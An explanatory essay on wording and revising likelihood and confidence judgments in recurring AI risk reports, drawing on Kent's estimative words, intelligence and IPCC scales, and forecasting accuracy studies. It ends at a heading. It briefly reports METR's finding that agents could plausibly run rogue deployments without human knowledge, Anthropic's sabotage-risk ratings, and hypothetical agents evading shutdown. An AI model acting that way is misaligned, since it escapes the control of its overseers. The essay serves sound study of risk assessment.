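# Expressing and Revising Confidence in Recurring Reports on AI

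## What "likely" and "high confidence" mean in a recurring report

A recurring assessment is a report whose writers judge the same questions at intervals, mostly in words. Each issue is called an edition. The writers make judgments that go beyond the facts they collect, such as that an attack is unlikely, that a risk is very low, or that they have high confidence in some trend. These judgments involve two kinds of uncertainty. Likelihood is how probable the event or state of affairs is, and confidence is how solid the evidence and reasoning behind the judgment are. Intelligence analysts and climate scientists have argued for decades about how to express the two, and the writers of AI reports now face the same problem.

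Several recurring reports on AI already exist. More than 100 experts led by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio produced the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science of general-purpose AI, in February 2026, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The United Nations has assigned an annual report to its 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and a preliminary one came out in July 2026. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports on the risks of its own systems every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates other organizations' AI systems, studied the AI agents used within Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February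 to March 2026)* and designed the study to be repeated.

These writers expect to revise their reports. The UN panel wrote in its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) that in such a fast-moving field "any snapshot requires a commitment to revision". The International AI Safety Report's writers explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, published in Transformer, that they added shorter Key Updates between editions because one report a year could not keep up.

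### Sherman Kent and the "serious possibility"

The classic work on hedging words dates from the Cold War. Sherman Kent, a Yale historian, joined the CIA in 1950 and soon headed its Board of National Estimates, which oversaw the joint judgments of the US intelligence agencies. In March 1951 the Board issued an estimate on whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia that year. It concluded that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility".

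Kent's 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* describes what happened next. A few days after the estimate appeared, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the Board had meant. Kent answered that his own were about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This jolted the chairman, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board the same question. Each gave a somewhat different figure, the lowest about 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20.

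Kent's poll was informal, the board was small, and people were recalling what they had meant. Still, a gap of 60 percentage points is hard to explain by bad memory. The spread among the board members, who had worked on the text together, bothered Kent more than the misreading at the State Department. This was the twenty-ninth estimate in the series, so they might have spent five months agreeing on wording without agreeing on how likely events were.

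Kent and a fellow Board member, the lawyer Max Foster, drew up a remedy. Their first rule was that "possible" takes no modifier. They reserved the bare word for important matters that are neither certain nor impossible and for which the evidence supports no odds at all, so "serious possibility" and "distinct possibility" had to go. For everything else they wanted a chart. They began with eleven phrases and attached numbers to them, then saw that intelligence data could not support such fine distinctions and that readers would not hear them anyway. On the second attempt they started from the numbers and stopped at five bands:

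| Phrase | Center | Give or take about | Resulting range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points | 2–12% |

The chart has no phrase for a judgment of 15%, which falls between two bands. Kent accepted a growing list of synonyms, including "we believe" for "probable". If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, then "we believe it likely" literally means 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%. Kent ruled that "likely" should govern. He also saw that "unlikely", his synonym for "probably not", sounds like a dismissal, even though a 30% chance of something grave is well worth a policymaker's attention.

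That last difficulty also arises in reports on AI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August claims in one heading that models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. Other headings use "very unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". A reader used to Kent's chart would take "unlikely" on its own to mean a 20 to 40% chance. Anthropic doesn't have to follow that chart, but readers can't rule out that meaning from the word alone.

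### Poets and mathematicians

Kent never got his chart printed in the back of the estimates. Some colleagues liked it and pinned it to the wall, but many laughed. The most serious resistance came from people he disparagingly called "poets", as opposed to "mathematicians" like himself.

The poets held that writing about a speculative area of human affairs can convey a general sense and little more. One of them told Kent that assigning odds to words gave language a bogus precision. They also wanted to keep expressions such as "may well". An analyst might write that Khrushchev "may well" have had some plan in mind because the evidence would never support "probably", but "may" alone would lose a shade of meaning. Kent replied that this shade of meaning is a shade of probability, and that the analyst is hinting at odds without taking responsibility for them. R. Jack Smith, one of Kent's chief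 deputies, put the poets' side more bluntly when he said Kent was turning the office into "the biggest bookie shop in town", as Davis recounts in *Sherman Kent and the Profession of Intelligence Analysis* (2002). Kent said he would rather be a bookie than a poet, with an expletive before "poet".

Kent could not answer one of the poets' arguments, which was that readers can be poets too. A writer may choose "probable" with great care for a reader who takes from it only a general tone. Kent granted the point and deplored it. He gave better evidence for the problem than for his solution. In the Yugoslavia episode, authors and readers interpreted an undefined phrase differently, but Kent reported no trial of whether people who had the chart in front of them differed any less.

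"Plausible" can be as ambiguous as "serious possibility." METR concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report* that AI agents inside the four companies "plausibly" had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, meaning groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it "plausible" that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The size of that disagreement depends on the probability METR had in mind. If it was one in four, Anthropic could accept the figure and still believe that its models were probably below the threshold, but if it was two in three, the two organizations disagreed on the main question.

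### Likelihood and confidence

Kent's chart covers likelihood only. His own examples show why that is not enough.

The essay opens with an officer briefing on reconnaissance photographs of a new airfield. The officer remarks that the country could easily lengthen the runways and that sooner or later it "probably" will. On the chart, "probably" means around 75%. The officer has almost no evidence for this high likelihood and is reasoning from the logic of the situation. The other government may not have made up its mind.

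Later in the essay, Kent imagined ten horses in a starting gate, one of them with three legs. That horse could conceivably win, but the likelihood is very low. The basis for that judgment is about as strong as possible, because anyone at the track can see that the horse is missing a leg.

Kent did not distinguish likelihood from confidence in these terms, and at one point he blurred the two. Photo-interpreters of his day called a building's function "probable" when the evidence for it was strong and other functions looked quite doubtful. Kent translated their "probable" into his own "almost certain", treating it as a statement of odds, although it was partly a grade of their evidence. Intelligence Community Directive 203, the current US standard for analysis, has analysts keep likelihood and confidence separate.

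Readers need both likelihood, which is the figure to act on today, and confidence, which indicates how far that figure could move when new evidence arrives. A veterinary report on the three-legged horse would change nobody's bet, whereas a single intercepted construction order could raise the runway judgment from 75% to near certainty, and a canceled one could lower it sharply. When a report will come out again in six months, it helps readers to know in advance how much a judgment could change. Low confidence does not reduce the stated likelihood, though. If the briefing officer already took the thin evidence into account when choosing "probably", a reader who lowers the likelihood again is counting the same doubt twice.

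Low confidence describes the state of the evidence and doesn't mean even odds. The UN panel listed questions on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including whether the productivity gains from AI in single tasks will add up to gains for whole economies. Someone who read this as a fifty-fifty forecast, or as a polite way of saying no, would be adding odds that the panel did not give. Kent reserved the word "possible", with no qualifier, for much the same situation.

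### Judging the judges

Nobody attacked Yugoslavia in 1951, but that does not prove Kent's 65% wrong, since events with that probability fail to happen about a third of the time. It does not prove the colleagues at 20% and 80% wrong either, and the published phrase was loose enough to cover all three estimates. Even a notorious miss is hard to grade by itself. In September 1962, Kent's office argued in an estimate that the Soviet Union would not put offensive missiles in Cuba. Donald Steury, who edited *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* (1994), ranks this among the worst blunders in the history of US intelligence estimates. But events that an analyst gives a 10% chance should happen now and then, and only a run of judgments can show whether they happen too often.

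Calibration and discrimination both matter in such a run. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a team is well calibrated, about seven in ten of the events it rates at 70% should happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

A team can have good calibration without discrimination, and vice versa. If thirty out of a hundred questions turn out "yes", a team that answered 30% to every question is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so its readers can't tell which thirty to worry about. A team that gave 55% to each of those thirty and 45% to each of the other seventy sorted the questions without error, but it is badly calibrated, because everything it put at 55% happened and nothing it put at 45% did.

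When a report states its confidence in words, discrimination is easier to check than calibration. Nobody can test the calibration of "unlikely" until someone assigns the word a range of probabilities, but testing discrimination only requires knowing how the terms are ranked. If events a company calls "very unlikely" happen as often as those it calls "somewhat unlikely", its terms don't distinguish less likely events from more likely ones, whatever percentages it had in mind.

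### What repetition adds

Readers of a series can compare the wording of two editions, which Kent's policymaker could not do with a single estimate on Yugoslavia. A change in wording seems to show that the world has changed, and the same wording seems to show that it hasn't. Either inference can be wrong, even when the report uses a likelihood scale. On Kent's chart, a judgment can rise from 64% to 86% and remain "probable", then become "almost certain" when it reaches 88%.

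Anthropic's reports on the risk that its own models act against their developers' intentions show how a repeated rating can hide a change in risk. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". In February 2026, Anthropic rated it "very low but not negligible" for Claude Opus 4.6. Dropping "fully" was probably an editing change rather than a sign that the risk had grown slightly, but a reader can't tell from the two phrases alone. In April, Anthropic rated the risk for the more capable Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic believed the risk had risen, but the headline rating was still "very low", so a reader who tracked only those two words from October to April would have missed the increase.

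In August Anthropic raised the rating to "low", and Axios headlined its story *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The headline was fair for this risk, since Anthropic had raised its estimate, citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

The same two ratings also appeared in that edition for a quite different reason. Anthropic had discovered that conversations with its contractors had been running without its bioweapon filters, a gap that already existed when it published its February report. It therefore revised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had learned more about the February risk, but a reader who compared only the published ratings would have mistaken this correction for an increase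 in risk.

Confidence can also change while the verdict stays the same, so a reader who compares only verdicts will miss the change. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic judged in August that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its progress, a threshold the company uses for the risks of automated research. But Anthropic said it was "less confident in this assessment" than in earlier reports, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered the models' gains.

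## Wording a judgment so that the next edition can test it

Readers can follow a judgment from one edition to the next only if both editions address the same question. Often the question in the first edition is too vague to answer again in the next. This section and later ones use an invented example, a report published every six months on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Its first draft contains the sentence "AI agents may cause serious losses."

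Nobody would dispute that, and nobody could catch the writers out over it later. Before publishing, they replace it with this:

> By 31 December 2028 a national government will attribute losses above US$100 million to an AI agent acting against its operator's instructions.

The new sentence doesn't include a likelihood yet. It describes something that either will or won't have happened by a specific date, and the writers can now decide how probable they think it is.

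### What is wrong with "may"

Kent listed "could", "may" and "might" as stand-ins for "possible", so they give no odds, and a judgment that uses them can't be scored. If a report says that agents may cause an enormous loss in 2027, it will be right whether or not they do. The next edition can't revise the judgment either. After a bad six months, the writers could move up to "may well", which nobody can convert into a number, or jump to "will". Tetlock and Gardner write in *Superforecasting* (2015) that a forecaster who uses these words could be "saying almost anything".

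A survey from Kent's time mostly bears this out. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers what odds they attached to 41 expressions. Wark counted a consensus when at least 70% of the answers fell within 10 percentage points of the most common one. "Could" and "might" did not meet that threshold. "May" did, with 73% of analysts within 10 points of even odds. But Wark recorded a range as its midpoint, so an answer of 10% to 90% counted as 50%. Some of the analysts who appeared to agree on "may" perhaps thought it ruled out very little.

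A second problem with "could" is that it can describe a capability as well as a forecast. Kent noted that analysts wrote that the Soviets "could develop" a certain radar when they meant only that the Soviets had the means. Similarly, someone who writes "AI agents could cause serious losses" might be describing a laboratory test in which an agent moved money without permission, or making a forecast about actual banks. Writers who mean the first should write "can" and name the test.

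### Event, threshold, source and conditions

*Analytic Standards* (Directive 203, 2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, tells analysts to address the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome so that someone can later assess their accuracy. Describing the nature of the outcome usually takes the most work.

A testable judgment names an event, or a state of affairs that either holds or doesn't on a given date. Published forecasts often lack one. In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) extracted 237 forecasts from 14 documents by US intelligence agencies and private firms and asked raters which had come true. One firm, Stratfor, had predicted that the nuclear crisis would probably end with Tehran "backing down", but after a negotiated settlement each side can claim that the other backed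 down. A US estimate on Iraq described Turkey as "determined to eliminate" a Kurdish safe haven across the border. Determination is an attitude, so Lehner's team had to reword the statement as a prediction that Turkey would succeed. Three readers of the estimate gave that prediction probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, and the two raters disagreed about whether it had happened. Across all the documents, when two raters both gave a definite verdict, they agreed only 79% of the time.

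The invented report uses a threshold of US$100 million in place of an adjective such as "serious". A third of Wark's respondents refused to put a figure on a "significant" portion, and nearly half refused for "considerable". AI developers use a similar term, "meaningful uplift", for the help a model might give someone making a biological weapon. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the phrase as aimed at the right worry but too loose to enforce consistently. The paper contrasts it with California's SB 53, which sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The invented report's threshold is lower because it concerns serious losses well short of catastrophe.

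Choosing the source that will settle a judgment deserves as much care as defining the event. Jackson's team drew on a workshop of 22 experts, who pointed out that it is hard to tell how much AI, rather than people, was responsible for an incident. Public trackers of software vulnerabilities typically omit AI's role even when other sources confirm it, and sources differ widely in their damage estimates. The invented report's writers avoid these problems by making the government's finding part of the event, so in 2029 they will only have to check whether there is a finding, without investigating any losses themselves.

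Even a well-chosen source can fail, so it helps to add a line naming a fallback. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI agents draft 14,073 forecasting questions, kept the best 1,499 and settled them a few months later. A human expert checked 100 of these and found three that nobody could properly settle, all because of the source. A US government shutdown had stopped the data collection for one, and the named sources for the other two never published the figure. The team estimated that about 4% of its questions were void in this way, compared with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus, a forecasting platform where people write the questions.

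Bosse's team also found that "no" can be harder to establish than "yes". A US attack on Greenland would be so widely reported that a lack of news is enough to answer "no". That isn't true of whether the US Treasury added five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list, and the AI agents that relied on a lack of news got that question wrong. Similarly, a government finding of US$100 million in losses would make the news, but if the threshold were US$1 million, the writers would have to search regulators' files in dozens of countries before they could record a "no".

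Conditions are the part of a judgment that writers most easily misuse. Kent described estimators who were pressed for a judgment they couldn't make. They wrote that something would probably continue "but only if" several other things held, and then never estimated those other things. A condition is useful when it has its own event and date, as in one of Bosse's questions: if a federal shutdown occurs between 15 October and 31 December 2025, will at least three states pay to keep national parks open? If there is no shutdown in that period, nobody scores the question. The invented report's judgment has no conditions, so it will be scored whatever governments or developers do in the meantime.

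Decision analysts check such wording by imagining a clairvoyant who knows every past and future fact but has no judgment. If the clairvoyant would have to ask what the writers meant, the wording isn't finished. "Serious losses" clearly fails this test. The new sentence is better, but it doesn't specify whether a minister's remark in an interview counts as attribution, whether US$100 million refers to one incident or a year's total, or whether an agent hijacked by a criminal counts. The writers answer these questions in a note. They require a written finding by a national ministry or regulator, apply the figure to a single incident, and count a hijacked agent if it acted against its operator's instructions.

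### Fixed dates and rolling horizons

A forecast without an end date can be impossible to prove wrong or impossible to prove right. In *The Power of Precise Predictions*, Tetlock cites Dick Cheney's warning that the nuclear deal with Iran "will lead to a nuclear-armed Iran". Events could prove that right but never wrong, because Iran might always get the bomb later. David Mandel, a defence scientist who studied Canadian intelligence forecasts, quotes a forecast with the opposite problem in Policy Options. Analysts thought it almost certain that distrust would keep a country and an armed group from forming a stronger alliance. Such an alliance would prove them wrong, but they could never be proved right, because one might still form later.

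A vague date makes a judgment only slightly easier to test. Of Wark's respondents, 19% took "next few years" to mean two to three years, 30% two to four, and 34% two to five. The first US National Intelligence Estimate, in November 1950, specified the month in its title, which *Notes on Estimating* gives as "Prospects for Communist Armed Action in the Philippines During November".

A recurring report can keep a fixed end date from edition to edition, or use a rolling horizon such as "in the next 24 months", which restarts with each edition. Suppose, for illustration, that the invented report first appears at the end of 2026 and its writers give their event a 10% chance by 31 December 2028. The chance that the event doesn't happen in those 24 months is then 0.9. If the event is equally likely at any time, the chance that it doesn't happen in any 12 of those months is the square root of 0.9,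 or 0.949. So after a first year without the event, the chance that it happens by the end date is 5.1%. With *m* months left and no event so far, the chance is 1 − 0.9^(*m*/24).

| Months left until the fixed date | Chance by 31 December 2028 | Chance in the next 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 10% | 10% |
| 18 | 7.6% | 10% |
| 12 | 5.1% | 10% |
| 6 | 2.6% | 10% |

Both columns describe a constant danger, but a reader who saw only the middle column might think that agents were getting safer. The opposite mistake is easier to miss. If the writers leave the fixed-date figure at 10% when 12 months remain, they have doubled the rate at which they expect the event.

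Assuming a constant rate may be wrong for AI. If the writers expect the danger to be twice as high in the second year as in the first, an uneventful first year lowers 10% only to 6.8%. Official delays also make a quiet first few months weak evidence of safety. Bosse's team noticed that when a large institution announces a plan, it almost never follows through within three months. Governments are unlikely to issue findings of blame any faster, so a loss in November 2028 would probably come too late to count.

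Rolling horizons suit ongoing dangers and readers who always plan the same distance ahead, such as an insurer that renews policies every year. They let readers compare editions without adjusting for different time spans. But the windows overlap, so in a half-yearly report with a 24-month horizon, one event can make four judgments come true, and ten years of editions contain only five windows that don't overlap. Fixed dates are better for judgments that the writers plan to score, and for readers with a deadline of their own, such as the day a law expires. The invented report uses a fixed date for its main judgment. Its writers can add a version with a later date before the first runs out, so that they are never left with only a judgment about the next three weeks. Where they use a rolling horizon, they should print the day it ends.

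### When the definition moves

Suppose another report, with a rolling horizon, puts the chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack costing more than US$100 million at 10%. In the next edition, its writers raise the threshold to US$1 billion to match the California law, and report 4%. Because far fewer attacks cost that much, the figure would have dropped even if the danger had stayed the same, and could have dropped even if the danger had risen.

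New risk categories can mislead in the same way. A report might give a 20% chance of a major misuse incident in one edition, then split misuse into cyber and biological incidents in the next, at 15% and 6%. Both new figures are lower than the old one, but if the two kinds of incident are independent, the chance of at least one is still about 20% (1 − 0.85 × 0.94).

The writers can fix this by printing the old and new wording side by side for one edition. In the cyberattack example, they would give 4% for losses above US$1 billion and perhaps 12% for losses above US$100 million. Readers could then see that the danger had gone up by the old measure and where the new series starts. After that, the writers can drop the old wording unless it has a fixed date that hasn't yet arrived. In that case, they should still report whether the forecast was right once the date passes, because otherwise they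 could escape any failing forecast by rewording it.

The meaning of a definition can change even when nobody edits it. Jackson's team expects that attacks carried out without AI will become harder to find as AI spreads into ordinary operations. At some point "AI-assisted cyberattack" may mean little more than "cyberattack", and a judgment worded the same way since 2026 would then cover something much broader. The writers would do well to reread their definitions for each edition, even those they don't plan to change.

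### Important questions that resist a test

The invented report's new sentence covers much less than the old one. It leaves out deaths and a thousand separate losses of US$1 million. It also leaves out harm from agents that follow a criminal operator's instructions, and losses that a government conceals or never traces. But if a government blamed an agent by mistake, the judgment would still come true. Strictly, the writers now estimate how likely a government is to blame an agent, which depends on politics and investigators' skill as well as on the agents.

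Many forecasters object to precision, and some told Lehner's team that demands for clarity kept them from expressing what they meant. A forecast that one side will "back down" is hard to score, but it conveys that the side will accept less than it wanted, which may be what a policymaker needs to know. Demands for clarity could also lead writers to choose questions because they are easy to settle. Bosse's team listed clear resolution among the primary qualities of a good question and relevance to decisions among the secondary ones. It also wanted questions that resolve soon and whose answers aren't nearly certain. Those priorities are sensible for a benchmark that compares forecasting systems, but a risk report that adopted them would drop most catastrophes, which are improbable and may be years away. ODNI similarly warns its analysts against avoiding difficult judgments for fear of being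 wrong.

The objection is a good reason to keep the broad judgment in print, but the writers can still add narrower indicators that are testable. If their concern is that people are losing control of AI agents, the US$100 million finding can be one indicator. Two others, both with a deadline of the end of 2027, might be whether a major insurer excludes losses caused by disobedient agents from its standard policy, and whether independent testers report an agent that evades shutdown on a live system. None of these amounts to losing control, but it would be hard to keep the same view of the danger if all three happened, or if none did.

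Risk modelers already work somewhat like this. Jackson's team describes "key risk indicators", such as scores on hacking benchmarks, which experts translate into the chance that each step of an attack succeeds. Participants in its workshop thought that several weak signals together could at least give the right order of magnitude. Bosse's team tested a related idea on 500 questions by having an AI system first forecast three to five subquestions for each. The Brier score, a measure of forecasting error where lower is better, fell from 0.141 to 0.132. The gain was small, and the subquestions had the benefit of research done two days later. The main questions could also be tested directly, so the experiment doesn't show that indicators can measure something as broad as losing control.

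Indicators also often move together. Jackson's team notes that a model good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection, so high scores on both are weaker evidence than two independent warnings would be. In the invented report, the insurer might change its policy because of the same loss that the government later investigated. ODNI tells analysts to identify, where appropriate, the indicators that would alter a judgment. The writers should also record in advance which way each indicator would move the judgment and roughly how strongly. Otherwise, once they know that the insurer kept its policy unchanged, they can easily decide that insurers were never much of a guide.

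## Choosing words, ranges or numbers for likelihood

The invented report gives a 10% chance that by the end of 2028 a government will blame an AI agent for a loss above US$100 million. The right word for that figure depends on the likelihood scale. An American intelligence analyst who follows Directive 203 would write "very unlikely". On the scale that the US National Intelligence Council printed in a 2017 assessment, 10% is "remote". A climate scientist could write either "unlikely" or "very unlikely", and Kent's chart used "almost certainly not".

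### Three scales

The three newer scales have seven bands each. ODNI's directive gives percentages for its bands. The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates the agencies' joint estimates, spaced its terms evenly along a line, and *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) converted the spacing into percentages. The third scale belongs to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research every few years. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets it out.

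| Word or nearest equivalent | ODNI | National Intelligence Council | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain, virtually certain | 95–99% | 86–100% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 72–85% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 57–71% | 66–100% |
| Even chance, about as likely as not | 45–55% | 43–56% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 29–42% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 15–28% | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance, remote, exceptionally unlikely | 1–5% | 0–14% | 0–1% |

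Only chances between 66% and 71% count as "likely" on all three scales. Both groups of intelligence analysts would call a 60% chance "likely", while a climate scientist would call it "about as likely as not".

The climate bands overlap because most of the words set only a floor or a ceiling. "Likely" means at least 66%, so it also covers an outcome the authors consider 97% certain. That suits scientists who can show that a probability exceeds some level but can't say by how much. It also lets a timid author choose the weaker word without being wrong. Mastrandrea's team calls the boundaries "fuzzy" and prefers that authors replace the words with a range, such as 90–95%, when they know enough to give one. The team also tells authors not to use "about as likely as not" when they don't know.

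ODNI offers analysts a second row of terms with the same ranges, in which "probable" replaces "likely" and "highly improbable" replaces "very unlikely". It strongly encourages them to use terms from only one row, and anyone who mixes rows must add a note explaining that the paired terms mean the same thing. The rule makes even more sense for a series of reports, because if an editor changes "likely" to "probable" between editions to avoid repetition, some readers will look for an event that explains the change.

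A range also doesn't show what kind of probability the word expresses. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, traced two "likely" findings in the panel's 2013 report to their sources. The estimate of warming from greenhouse gases came from confidence intervals. A 90% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 90% of uses, which isn't the same as a 90% chance that the value lies inside a particular interval. The estimate of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles came from Bayesian studies, which start from prior probabilities and update them on data. In a later report, the panel combined three studies that included both kinds. It took the narrowest range that covered them all, 0.8 to 1.3°C of human-caused warming for 2010–2019, and called that "likely" too. Dethier concludes that the word means only that the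 evidence fits the claim to a certain degree, by whatever method the scientists thought best.

Writers on AI rely on a similar mixture of evidence. One "likely" may rest on a straight-line extrapolation of a benchmark trend, and the next on a poll of forecasters. The 10% in the invented report is the writers' own judgment, and they should label it that way.

### What readers take the words to mean

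Wark's survey of analysts and policy officers shows how far people agree on such words without a scale in front of them. Analysts most often put "likely" at 70%, and 83% of them came within 10 points of that, which fits ODNI's band well. "Unlikely" fits much worse. Analysts most often put it at 20%, and four-fifths put it between 10% and 30%, whereas ODNI's band runs from 20% to 45%. An analyst who follows the directive can write "unlikely" for a 40% chance, and many readers will take it to mean about 20%.

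Wark also found that policy officers consistently read the words as weaker than analysts did. Analysts most often took "highly likely" to mean 90%, and policy officers 80%. Nine in ten analysts gave an answer close to the most common one for "probably", but the answers ranged from about 50% to 90%. For Kent's "serious possibility", they ranged from 25% to 95%.

Respondents disagreed most about phrases without any probability word. One test sentence described North Korea's respect for US power and added, "we do not expect them to change this basic attitude". Respondents' estimates of the probability of further provocations against South Korea ranged from 5% to 95%. The survey was informal, and Wark couldn't rule out that colleagues had discussed their answers, but that would have made the answers more alike.

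Readers generally seem to have more trouble with negative words such as "unlikely" than with positive ones. This is a problem for risk reports, because most of the outcomes they rate are improbable. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026), a review of the research, describes a large survey of the general public by Wintle and colleagues, whose respondents departed further from official guidelines on negative phrases than on positive ones. Mastrandrea's team adds that readers may interpret a word differently depending on how bad the outcome would be, so they may assign different probabilities to an "unlikely" shower and an "unlikely" flood. The team also notes that readers take a 10% chance of dying more seriously than a 90% chance of surviving, and suggests printing both figures.

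Friedman's team retells a case in which an undefined phrase misled a president. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs and topple Fidel Castro. Among themselves they put the chance of success at about 30%, but they wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". General David Gray, who drafted that wording, thought readers would take it to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favorable.

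A scale would have helped the Joint Chiefs only if they had used it. The 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the US election, mentioned above, included a chart of fourteen likelihood terms in seven bands, but as Friedman's team points out, its key judgments contain none of them. The analysts wrote "high confidence" and "moderate confidence" instead, so readers had to guess how probable the analysts thought the conclusions were. Writers who put the range in the sentence itself, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", are less likely to forget the chart, and their readers don't have to look for it.

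### "Likely", "plausible" and "may" in the International AI Safety Report

The second edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attaches no ranges to these words in its executive summary, introduction and first chapter. It uses "likely" there both for a forecast with no date, that AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks", and for an estimate of the present, that the share of people using AI in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America is "likely" below 10%. It also says that risk management measures "will likely fail to prevent some AI-related incidents". On ODNI's scale, that would leave at least a one in five chance that the measures prevent every incident from now on, which the writers clearly don't believe, since they describe incidents that have already happened.

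"Plausible" is vaguer. The writers present four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, in which it stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and they call all four plausible. The scenarios exclude one another, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, and at least one must have a chance of 25% or less, but readers can't tell which. The writers do say that experts disagree about which path is most likely. "Plausible" then means no more than Kent's bare "possible", and it is an honest choice if the evidence really supports no odds. But "plausible" covers both 5% and 40%, and a minister deciding whether to prepare for the fastest scenario would act differently at each.

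"May" appears in sentences such as the one on AI-driven manipulation, which isn't yet widespread but "may increase as capabilities improve". Almost no one would dispute that it may increase.

The first chapter does give percentages, mostly where Bengio's team cites outside forecasters. In one pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records, gave 8%. Both figures fall in ODNI's "very unlikely" band, although 20% is also the bottom of "unlikely". If Bengio's team had written "very unlikely" instead of the numbers, readers would not have learned that the specialists thought the acceleration two and a half times as likely as the superforecasters did.

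### What rounding to a word costs

Friedman's team measured how much accuracy forecasts lose when a band replaces a number. Its data came from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 volunteers made 888,328 forecasts, all in percentages, on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. The team then replaced each percentage with the midpoint of its band and recalculated the Brier scores.

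The arithmetic explains most of what they found. Suppose an event's true probability is *p* and a report gives it as *q*. The expected Brier score is then

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first term is unavoidable, and the second comes from rounding. A forecaster who believes 72% and writes "likely" on ODNI's scale has in effect given 67.5%, the midpoint. That adds 0.045², or about 0.002, to an expected score of 0.20, making it 1% worse. Near the ends of the scale, the same kind of rounding does proportionally far more damage because the unavoidable term is so small. If the true probability is 1%, the expected score without rounding is 0.0099. Using 7%, the midpoint of the Council's "remote" band, adds 0.0036, making the score 36% worse.

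The table shows the average rise in the Brier score in the tournament data. The three-band column represents reports that use only low, moderate or high confidence, and the two-band column represents reports that use only verbs such as "we assess".

| Forecasters | ODNI's bands | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
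| Trained groups | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

A few questions inflate the superforecasters' averages. Their median losses were 1.7%, 10.2%, 54.7% and 141.7%.

Friedman's team concludes that foreign policy analysts should add numbers to their words. The data are strong evidence against using "we assess" but much weaker evidence against using ODNI's scale, which reduced accuracy by less than 1% for most people. But the calculation assumes that readers interpret each term exactly as the scale intends, taking "unlikely" to mean 32.5%, for example. Wark's respondents most often took it to mean 20%. The 0.7% loss therefore applies only when everybody knows the scale by heart, and the real loss must be higher.

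The tournament's results don't support printing figures as precise as 11.3%. When free to choose their own figures, the volunteers made half of their forecasts in multiples of 10% and another quarter in other multiples of 5%. The average superforecaster could reliably use about eleven bands, or roughly one for every 10 percentage points. The forecasts looked only 76 days ahead on average, and the team says its data can't show whether such distinctions hold up over several years. A report on AI that looks two years ahead should probably use even wider bands, except at the low end, where 2% and 7% are very different risks.

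### The Pentagon's trial of percentages

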